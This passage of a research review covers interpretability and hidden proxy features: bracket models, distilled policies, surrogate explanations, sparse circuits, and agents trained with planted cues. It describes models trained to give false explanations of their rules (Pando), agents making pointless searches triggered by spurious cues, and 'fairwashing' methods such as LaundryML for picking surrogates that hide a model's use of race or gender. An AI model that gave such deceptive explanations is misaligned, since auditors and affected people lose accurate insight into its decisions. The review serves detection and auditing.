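In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether sequences of a single bracket type were valid. Every valid training sequence was properly nested and had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while every invalid one had unequal numbers. A model could therefore ignore the order of the brackets and use their counts as a proxy for validity. To distinguish counting from checking the order, they tested the models on sequences such as ) ) ( (, which have equal numbers but the wrong order.

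All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. In the test, some followed the nesting rule, others followed the counting rule, and a few accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket. That last rule misclassifies half of the invalid training sequences, so these models can't have been using it on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training, like the old goals that can persist in maze agents.

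The researchers then simplified the models by making every attention head spread its weight evenly over all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar data fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy in the test changed substantially, rising for some models and falling for others. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The models' attention patterns would have seemed almost unnecessary if judged only on familiar data.

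Yet the same attention patterns were useful for prediction, since models with heads that tracked nesting errors on familiar data usually followed the nesting rule in the test. But the most common type of these heads worked against the rule in the test, and evening out the attention of models with such heads made them more accurate. A pattern inside a network can therefore indicate which rule the network follows without helping to carry out that rule. Li and colleagues could establish the connection because they had hundreds of models and knew how each behaved in the test. An analyst with a single agent has no such set of models to compare. *Position* (2026) similarly recommends judging interpretations in general by whether they predict behaviour when a change in the data breaks competing shortcuts but preserves the proposed mechanism.

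Refitting a simplification on new data can help it match the original model there. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied tools that describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. When the kind of text changes, the activity shifts towards directions that the dictionary captures less well. The researchers realigned and refitted the dictionary using about 2,000 unlabelled samples of activity from the new text. They tested the small model GPT-2 on prompts that tend to elicit false answers. Replacing part of its activity with the dictionary's reconstruction changed its prediction error by 0.047 before the refit and by 0.001 afterwards.

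These results support the idea that the choice of sample causes part of the gap. But aligning the directions wasn't enough by itself. It lowered one measure of faithfulness from 0.74 to 0.44, and the measure improved only after Lim and colleagues also refitted the individual features. Refitting is a problem for an analyst looking for an unknown proxy, because it requires data from the setting where the proxy fails.

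Large models don't always show a gap between familiar and new data. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) reports that a few selected components of certain attention heads in Llama-70B had almost the same causal effect on a new version of a list-filtering task as on the familiar one (0.752 against 0.766). These components came from decomposing the heads' weights instead of their activity on a sample, which may have made them less dependent on the data.

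Compressing language models to make them cheaper to run also harms some abilities more than others. *UniComp* (2026) found that pruned and distilled models kept most of their factual knowledge but did much worse at reasoning, following instructions and working in several languages. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites similar losses on rare examples and long texts. These studies measure performance, so they don't show whether the compressed models reach their answers the same way the originals do.

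### From predictions to actions

Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger differences. The differences could also grow when a simplified policy acts in an environment, because its mistakes can lead it into states that the original never visits, as with the trees extracted for Pong.

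Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on policies in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They distilled trained agents into new networks and compared those networks in environments outside the training set. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target from different angles. A single distilled network, an average of 10 networks and an average of 100 all scored 1.17 in the training environments. In the new environments, they scored 0.78, 0.86 and 0.98.

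In a gridworld with four rooms, the original agent scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 in new layouts. Weltevrede and colleagues distilled it using three different sets of states, and averages of ten distilled networks matched its training score with every set. Those distilled on more varied states did better in new layouts, and the best did significantly better than the original agent. But the researchers did not compare individual actions, and they used distillation to improve the policies, not to make them smaller.

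A copy can differ from the original on new data even without compression. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained a small language model on reasoning problems with 11 to 14 steps, then distilled it into another model of the same size. The student achieved 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of this length, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 steps. When a smaller student diverges from its teacher on new data, its size may be only part of the cause.

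A simplified policy may also do better in new environments because of its inputs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined four papers in which policies written as programs had generalised better than neural networks. Simpler networks that received the same sparse observations as the programs generalised just as well. The programs' advantage in those papers therefore doesn't show that a neural policy must rely on proxies that a program avoids.

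The bracket experiment could be adapted directly to the maze agents that choose between cheese and the top right corner. One could fit a projection to a hidden layer using only training mazes, where the cheese is near the corner, and check that the agent's actions there stay the same. One would then move the cheese and compare the original and projected agents at the squares where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. If the projected agent headed for the corner more often than the original, the projection would have weakened the influence of the cheese. If it headed there less often, the projection would have weakened the influence of the corner.

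## Surrogate rules and explanations that left out a feature the model used

A surrogate can agree with the original model in almost every familiar case and still leave out a feature that the original relies on. The clearest experiments on this involve classifiers rather than policies. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a classifier that used race and gender, then produced rule-based surrogates that mentioned neither and still matched more than 97% of its decisions.

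### Bail decisions without race and gender

The classifier predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The data cover about 32,000 defendants from US state courts, with 37 features each. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features such a classifier should and should not use. The students clearly wanted it to leave out race and gender. They most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

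Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. It was itself a set of readable rules, so there was no doubt about what it relied on. One rule labels African American men who pay no rent as risky. The classifier correctly classified 83.3% of the defendants in the test data.

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main study. Each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

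| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The instructions warned the students that the rules showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much. With only about ten students per group, the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the difference between about 10% and at least 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. The reasons the students gave also centred on race and gender.

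The surrogate with race and gender had the highest fidelity, but only by 0.7 percentage points over Surrogate 3, a difference of about 56 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test data. Surrogate 2 also misrepresents the classifier by including jail terms and missed court dates, which the classifier ignores.

### Why fidelity doesn't identify the feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still leave out a feature the classifier uses. In their proof, the classifier uses one feature and the surrogate uses another that always has the same value, like g and p when they never differ.

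Real features seldom match perfectly, so a second result allows for some slack. It uses three quantities:

- e is the share of cases in which the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the classifier.
- r is the share in which the best model without the prohibited features disagrees with the classifier.
- a is the fidelity lost when the surrogate of that second model must also do without the prohibited features.

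There is then a surrogate without any prohibited features that disagrees with the classifier in at most

e + 2r + a

of all cases. If e and r are both 1% and a is 0, its fidelity is at least 97%.

The important quantity is r, which is small whenever the permitted features together contain the information in the prohibited ones. Several features can jointly stand in for race even if no single one does, and a reader of the surrogate would then see only a few ordinary conditions.

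### LaundryML: listing surrogates and choosing a fair-looking one

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how a company could exploit this to give the false impression that its model is fair, which is what "fairwashing" means. In their scenario, a group of people complain about the model's decisions and the company has to explain them. Their program, LaundryML, produces many rule lists that imitate the model, and the company can pick the one that suits it. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case.

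LaundryML looks for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK.

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the list and the model differ. Unfairness is the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in how often they get the favourable prediction. K is the number of rules, and β and λ set how much unfairness and length count. The search works as follows:

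1. LaundryML labels the complainants' data with the model's decisions and finds the rule list with the lowest score.
2. For each condition in this list, it bans the condition and finds the best list without it.
3. It takes the best list it has found but not yet processed, and repeats step 2 with that list's conditions.
4. It stops after 50 lists.

The bans are what produce variety, since each one forces the search to find other features that do the same job.

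One of the datasets, Adult Income, describes 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model's unfairness between men and women was 0.13. Aïvodji and colleagues ran LaundryML with 12 combinations of β and λ, discarded every rule list with more than half the model's unfairness, and kept the one with the highest fidelity. This list agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases and had an unfairness of 0.058. A separate tool that ranks features by influence placed gender second for the model and last for the rule list.

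The result was much less convincing on a dataset about reoffending, where the chosen list matched only 74.8% of the model's decisions, so how well fairwashing works depends on the data.

Explaining a single decision proved easier, because matching one decision puts almost no limit on which features a surrogate uses. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women from the Adult Income data who had received the unfavourable prediction. For each woman, the rule list had to match the model's decision about her and treat men and women similarly among people like her. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a list with zero unfairness for each woman.

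### New people and other models

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested whether surrogates made to satisfy one group of complainants also work on a second group, using four datasets, four types of model and three types of surrogate. The surrogates' fidelity and unfairness were about the same for people whose data had not been used to fit them. An auditor who brings in a second group would therefore catch only a few of these surrogates.

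The surrogates also matched models they had not been trained to imitate. In one test on Adult Income, a logistic regression trained to imitate a neural network matched 95% of the network's decisions. It also matched 94%, 95% and 93% of the decisions of three other models. The network and those three models were each right about 85% or 86% of the time and probably made mostly the same decisions.

Aïvodji and colleagues worry that a company could reuse an old surrogate after updating its model. The result also matters for understanding a model, because a surrogate can have high fidelity and still be wrong about which features the model uses. If one surrogate fits four models about equally well and those models use different features, it must be wrong about the features of at least one of them.

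One proposal is to examine the whole range of good surrogates instead of a single one. If L* is the disagreement of the best surrogate, the Rashomon set contains every surrogate whose disagreement is at most (1 + τ)L*. With L* at 5% and τ at 0.2, it includes all surrogates that disagree with the model in up to 6% of cases. The lowest and highest unfairness in the set then show how much good surrogates can differ. This range was wider for Adult Income than for the reoffending data, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income.

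### Leaving a feature out by accident

Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately excluded race from their surrogates, and LaundryML searches for rule lists that look fair. But a surrogate can also omit a feature the model used when nobody is trying to hide it. For example, when β is 0, LaundryML's score is disagreement + λK, so it looks only for a short and accurate list.

If λ is 0.005, as in some of the experiments, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 0.5% of cases. Suppose a model uses race, but a list without race already reproduces all but 0.4% of its decisions. A rule about race would reduce disagreement by 0.004 and add 0.005 to the penalty, so the best list leaves race out. In a dataset of 32,000 people, that list would disagree with the model on 128 decisions.

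The experiments don't show how often this happens, because they didn't compare honestly built surrogates with models known to use a particular feature. A preference for short rules doesn't favor innocuous features. If race is the shortest way to describe a pattern, the short rules will include race, even when the model uses several other features instead. Deliberate selection, by contrast, always hides the feature that someone wants to hide. The final rules may look the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which occurred without knowing how the analyst obtained them.

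Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues proved in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022) that even an honestly built surrogate can make a model look fairer than it is, simply because the surrogate is imperfect. A somewhat smaller gap between groups in the surrogate therefore doesn't prove deceit. Suppose a model approves 40% of men and 20% of women. A surrogate copies 95% of its approvals and wrongly approves 5% of the people it rejected, with the same error rates for both groups. The surrogate then approves 41% of men and 23% of women, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. This happens because most of the wrong approvals go to the group with more rejections.

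### Signals that nobody suspects

The law students knew that race and gender might matter and looked for them. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They imagined an engineer who receives a network that recognises knee arthritis by a hospital's tag on the X-ray, and asked whether explanations of its decisions would alert her to the tag.

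The researchers trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising dog breeds. In each task, they added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of only one class.

To check whether a network relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They classed a network as flawed if adding the signal switched its answer to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if every signal did so less than 10% of the time. This tested reliance directly, so the researchers knew what a correct explanation should show.

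They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Importance maps, made with four different methods.
- Concept activation, which measures how strongly an idea affects the network's output. The user has to supply example images of the idea, such as hospital tags.
- Training-image rankings, which list the training images that most influenced a decision.

If the user already suspected the tag and looked at an image that contained it, the maps helped somewhat. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. For the hand X-rays, maps of flawed networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. The maps often highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. For the blurred background, maps of flawed networks scored at most 0.21.

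On ordinary X-rays without a tag, the maps of flawed and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a user to the flaw. Their rule of thumb treats scores up to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps from three of the four methods did differ. But the engineer has only one network, with no normal one to compare it to, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

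Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. It missed the blur even when they supplied that as a concept. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as particular finger joints, they found no significant difference between flawed and normal networks. They also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed with stripes and blur.

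The training-image rankings could even make a flawed network look sound. A common quality check counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the image in question, and flawed networks did better on this check than normal ones.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them were told about possible false signals. The table shows the median ratings.

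| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Flawed, not told | Flawed, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who didn't know about the signals, explanations lowered the rating of flawed classifiers from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop that left these users undecided. Only people who knew about the signals and used concept activation gave a clearly negative rating.

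None of these methods extracts rules, so the study doesn't show that a decision tree would also have missed the signals. The tree for Pong did reveal an unsuspected proxy, the opponent's paddle, but the paddle appears in every frame, whereas the hospital tag is missing from most X-rays.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to let people query the model instead of giving them a single set of rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool that could show, for example, how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. The result is encouraging, but the group was tiny, and these students already thought race and gender should play no part, so they had reason to ask about them. An engineer who has never thought about hospital tags would not ask about them.

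Shamsabadi and colleagues propose comparing a surrogate's fidelity across groups. Suppose again that a model approves 40% of men and 20% of women, and a company wants a surrogate that approves 30% of each. The simplest way is to reject a quarter of the men the model approved and approve an eighth of the women it rejected. The surrogate then disagrees with the model about 10% of men and 10% of women, so its fidelity is 90% in both groups, even though all its errors for men are rejections and all its errors for women are approvals.

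Their test, FRAUD-Detect, therefore measures each type of error separately. It calculates how often the surrogate copies or reverses the model's approvals and rejections in each group. It then measures the gap between the two groups' rates with a standard statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold. In one comparison on the reoffending data, halving a decision tree's unfairness roughly quadrupled the divergence.

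The threshold is hard to set because even surrogates built honestly make somewhat different errors in different groups. A company that knows about the test can stay just below the threshold. For one model with an unfairness of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 still allowed a surrogate with no unfairness. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate had an unfairness of 0.107, which still hid half of the model's unfairness. The auditor must also know which groups to compare, so the test can't find a feature the auditor doesn't already suspect.

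In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether an auditor can tell when someone has selected a convenient explanation of what would have changed a decision. For example, a bank might tell a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two years longer, without mentioning that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first by the provider's real criterion, such as changing as few features as possible.

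In one test, the auditor had the provider's code, random seeds and stated criterion, while the provider secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status. The explanations for the first ten people looked consistent with the stated criterion, but eight of those for the first hundred did not.

Cherry-picking was harder to detect when the auditor didn't know the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that could change any feature and one that could not change the sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted run gave explanations with fewer changes on average, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better than the unrestricted ones. The search stops at the first explanation that works, so chance often affected the number of changes more than the restriction did.

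Even if an auditor can reproduce an explanation exactly, the provider may have tried other procedures first and not disclosed them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend rules that apply before anyone sees the results, such as seeds fixed in advance, a full description of the procedure and common standards for each industry.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that methods applied to a finished model can never certify that its reasoning is fair, because observational data can't establish this without assumptions about cause and effect. That seems right for records of past decisions, but it is easier to find out whether a model relies on one particular input. An auditor who can send the model new cases can change only the entry for race and see whether the decision changes. This test would not reveal whether other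 entries, such as a postcode, stand in for race.

### From classifiers to policies

The argument about correlated features applies directly to policies, with states in place of people and actions in place of decisions. The effect of a length penalty also applies, since extracted trees are usually limited in how many tests or leaves they can have. Fidelity can also be compared across groups of states, if one group consists of the states where two suspected features disagree.

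Selection also happens with policies, usually without intent to deceive. VIPER and INTERPRETER, for example, keep the best of several trees. Someone publishing a tree could follow the advice of Hinns and colleagues by fixing the inputs, seeds and selection rule in advance and reporting how often the rejected trees used the same features as the published one.

Rewarding a surrogate for its return can hide a proxy, as in the example with g and p. This reward works much like LaundryML's penalty on unfairness. Both add a second aim alongside fidelity and favour surrogates that behave better than the original.

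Other results carry over less well to trained agents. The law students judged whether a model should use race, and we don't know how people would react to a rule about an opponent's paddle. The classifier studies used fixed sets of people, so they couldn't show how fidelity changes when a surrogate's actions determine which states come next.

When many surrogates fit an agent well, an analyst could use them to find tests that distinguish between two suspected features. The analyst would fit the best surrogate that omits the first feature and the best one that omits the second. If only one surrogate has high fidelity, the feature it lacks is probably not essential to the agent's behaviour in the recorded states. If both have high fidelity, the analyst can't use fidelity to choose between them, but any state in which they choose different actions is a good place to test the agent. If they never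 differ in the recorded states, the analyst has to build new states in the simulator.

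## Language models: sparse circuits and false cues for tool use

The Pong trees relied on a short list of the game's objects. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, whose input may be any text, so researchers have simplified what happens inside the model instead. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to find and remove a classifier's reliance on gender. The best evidence that language model agents rely on proxy features comes from *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which did not use simplification. It planted false cues in the training questions and measured how the agents reacted.

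### Finding the features that affect an output

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. A single number in this list often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activation as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

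x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features. The constant b is the same for all inputs, and ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 features for every number in the activation. These autoencoders still failed to reproduce 1–15% of the variation.

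A feature can be active without affecting the output, so the next step is to select those that do affect it. Let m be a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The effect of a feature on input x is

m(x, with the feature set to 0) − m(x).

Calculating each feature's effect separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. They kept the features whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. These features and the connections between them form a sparse feature circuit.

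When a model had to choose a verb form that agrees with its subject, a circuit made of autoencoder features preserved most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to preserve half of the performance. Arora, Wu and colleagues later found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that one type of neuron gives circuits as sparse as those made of autoencoder features, so this comparison is no longer a strong argument for autoencoders.

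### SHIFT: professions and gender

Marks and colleagues used such circuits in a procedure called SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming):

1. Find the features that most affect a classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero inside the model.
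4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data with these features still removed.

They tested SHIFT on a classifier that used Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table shows the results on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

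| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Further training after removal | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Male nurses and female professors are the cases that distinguish a classifier that uses gender from one that uses profession. Judging by the figures, the original classifier followed gender in about 75% of these cases, and in about 15% after the removal. Step 3 changes the original classifier without retraining it, so the drop is good evidence that the original relied on gender.

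Gender and profession couldn't be separated from the training data alone, so the researchers using SHIFT interpreted the features with the help of general text, where the two often appear separately. They could then decide which features to remove without biographies of male nurses or female professors.

The experiment was a weak test of the method, though. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that most of the improvement came from removing ten features right after the model's input, before the model has combined information from different words. Removing only these raised accuracy to 85.6% overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing only the other 45 features gave 84% and 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, then training a new classifier on an early layer, gave 93.7% and 89.2%. A person would have to suspect gender already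 to think of deleting those words, whereas SHIFT can show them a feature they didn't suspect. But the experiment doesn't show that SHIFT would work for a proxy that isn't tied to particular words.

### Later tests of sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, turned SHIFT into an automatic score. A program picks the features to remove, and the score is

S = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

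With the figures from the table, S would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the score could fall as an autoencoder trained, which would mean that an untrained one is better. On artificial data with known features, autoencoders that recovered those features better tended to get lower scores when the program removed many features. The score is therefore a poor guide to which autoencoders can isolate a proxy. This is a problem with the benchmark more than with SHIFT, where a person chooses what to remove.

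A more direct test is to plant a rule in a model and check whether an analyst can recover it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 language models. Each model learned to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as the price and colour of a car, using a hidden decision tree that depended on only one to four of them. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. The analyst, another language model, received ten decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then had to predict further decisions.

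When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. Otherwise, gradient-based methods improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that most tools mainly reflected which fields and values appeared in the input, rather than which ones determined the decision. The autoencoders came from an existing public collection, so they may have lacked features for the newly planted rules. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find an unknown proxy, because the rules were short and all the candidate fields had names.

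### Training a model to be sparse

Another approach is to make a model simple while training it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the number of weights it keeps. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. A weight set to zero can become non-zero again later in training, unlike in the pruning experiments on game-playing agents.

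The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They trained a mask to select which parts of the model to keep, and froze the rest at their average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on its task collapsed.

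These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. For a given total number of weights, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model or to explain one fully.

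### A circuit that revealed a proxy

One of the circuits decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. The intended feature is the nesting depth, but the circuit uses the density of opening brackets. One attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second checks whether the average is above a threshold. With k opening brackets among n tokens, the average is proportional to k/n. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so in short lists the average is a good proxy for depth. It is less reliable in long lists, because two opening brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05.

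Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore treat a long nested list as flat, and would treat a flat list as nested if an earlier comment contained unmatched opening brackets. Both predictions were correct. The long lists also caused errors in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar capability. This is probably the best example of simplification exposing a proxy in a language model, because the researchers derived a specific distinguishing test from the small circuit and the original model failed it.

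The dense models' errors are weaker evidence about how those models work. Attention tends to spread out over longer texts in any transformer, so a dense model could fail on long lists without averaging brackets the way the sparse model does. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. These are only two hand-picked cases, and they show that the translated signals can influence the dense model, but not that it uses the same circuit.

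### A circuit that invented one

Pruning can also produce a proxy that the original model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the method with small models trained on children's stories. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences about two people of opposite genders. In those sentences, the model can get the right answer by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the gender of the second.

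When both people had the same gender, the second rule always gave the wrong pronoun. The original model still got 81% of these sentences right, compared with 89% of those with opposite genders, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the resulting circuits met the target on the opposite-gender sentences. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they had apparently switched to relying on the second name.

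Anyone who read one of those circuits would have concluded that the original model had a flaw it didn't have. Friedman and colleagues had found simplified transformers that diverged from the original on new data, but here the obvious cause is that the pruning data didn't distinguish between the two names.

Drori also looked for circuits that did a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for similar performance on a sensible pronoun task. The original model had no reason to learn this rule, so pruning must have assembled it from parts that normally do something else.

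Drori set the deleted parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori suspects that using averages might give more faithful circuits, but it also led to circuits of about 100 nodes for the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name. A reply to Drori's post proposes a stricter criterion, under which the circuit must keep working no matter which deleted parts an adversary restores. This should make it harder for a circuit to succeed only because pruning removed parts that would have interfered with it.

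Researchers can also interpret a sparse model's weights without first pruning the model for a task, which would keep a narrow set of examples from determining which parts to delete. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. However, replacing a dense model's components with sparse ones risks misrepresenting how the model reaches its answers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with known workings, in which a popular replacement method turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers.

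### Planting false cues for tool use

Yang and colleagues studied agents that can search the web or run Python code while answering a question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. Search is useful for the factual questions and Python for the maths. The reward depended only on the final answer, so an agent could make a pointless search, ignore the result and still earn full reward.

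In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The cue was a made-up web index label, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these affects whether a question requires a search. After training, they gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often the agent searched on DeepMath (difficult problems) and GSM8K (school-level word problems).

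| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Web index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

Because each pair of tests used the same problems, the cue must have caused the extra searches. In agents trained without cues, adding one raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. Measuring accuracy would often have revealed little of the cue's effect. For example, the agent solved 53.4% of the DeepMath problems with the web index label and 54.0% without it.

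The cue substantially raised the search rate only when it was a fairly reliable sign of a factual question during training. For the answer tags, Yang and colleagues varied the percentage of cued questions that were factual. At 80%, the cue raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70% the effect was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was about 1 to 2 points. The threshold may differ for other cues, and each result comes from a single training run.

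### Competence and the choice of cue

The same method did not teach agents to use Python in response to a cue. Yang and colleagues added code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems in training and then tested the agents on factual questions. The cues raised Python use by at most 5.2 points, and agents trained without them showed similar differences.

Yang and colleagues think this is because the agents improved at only one of the tasks. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. To check whether the cues themselves were responsible, the researchers swapped them. Search-related cues attached to maths problems produced no clear shortcut. Code-related cues attached to factual questions raised searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. So a shortcut seems to require both a task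 the agent is learning and a cue whose meaning fits the tool.

The evidence for the role of competence is still thin, because it comes from comparing one task the agents improved at with one they didn't, and the two tasks also differ in subject and tool. A better test would be to train the agents until they improve at maths, then test the code cues again.

### Rewarding only necessary tool calls

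To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary to solve the question. The new reward was

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct (otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls.

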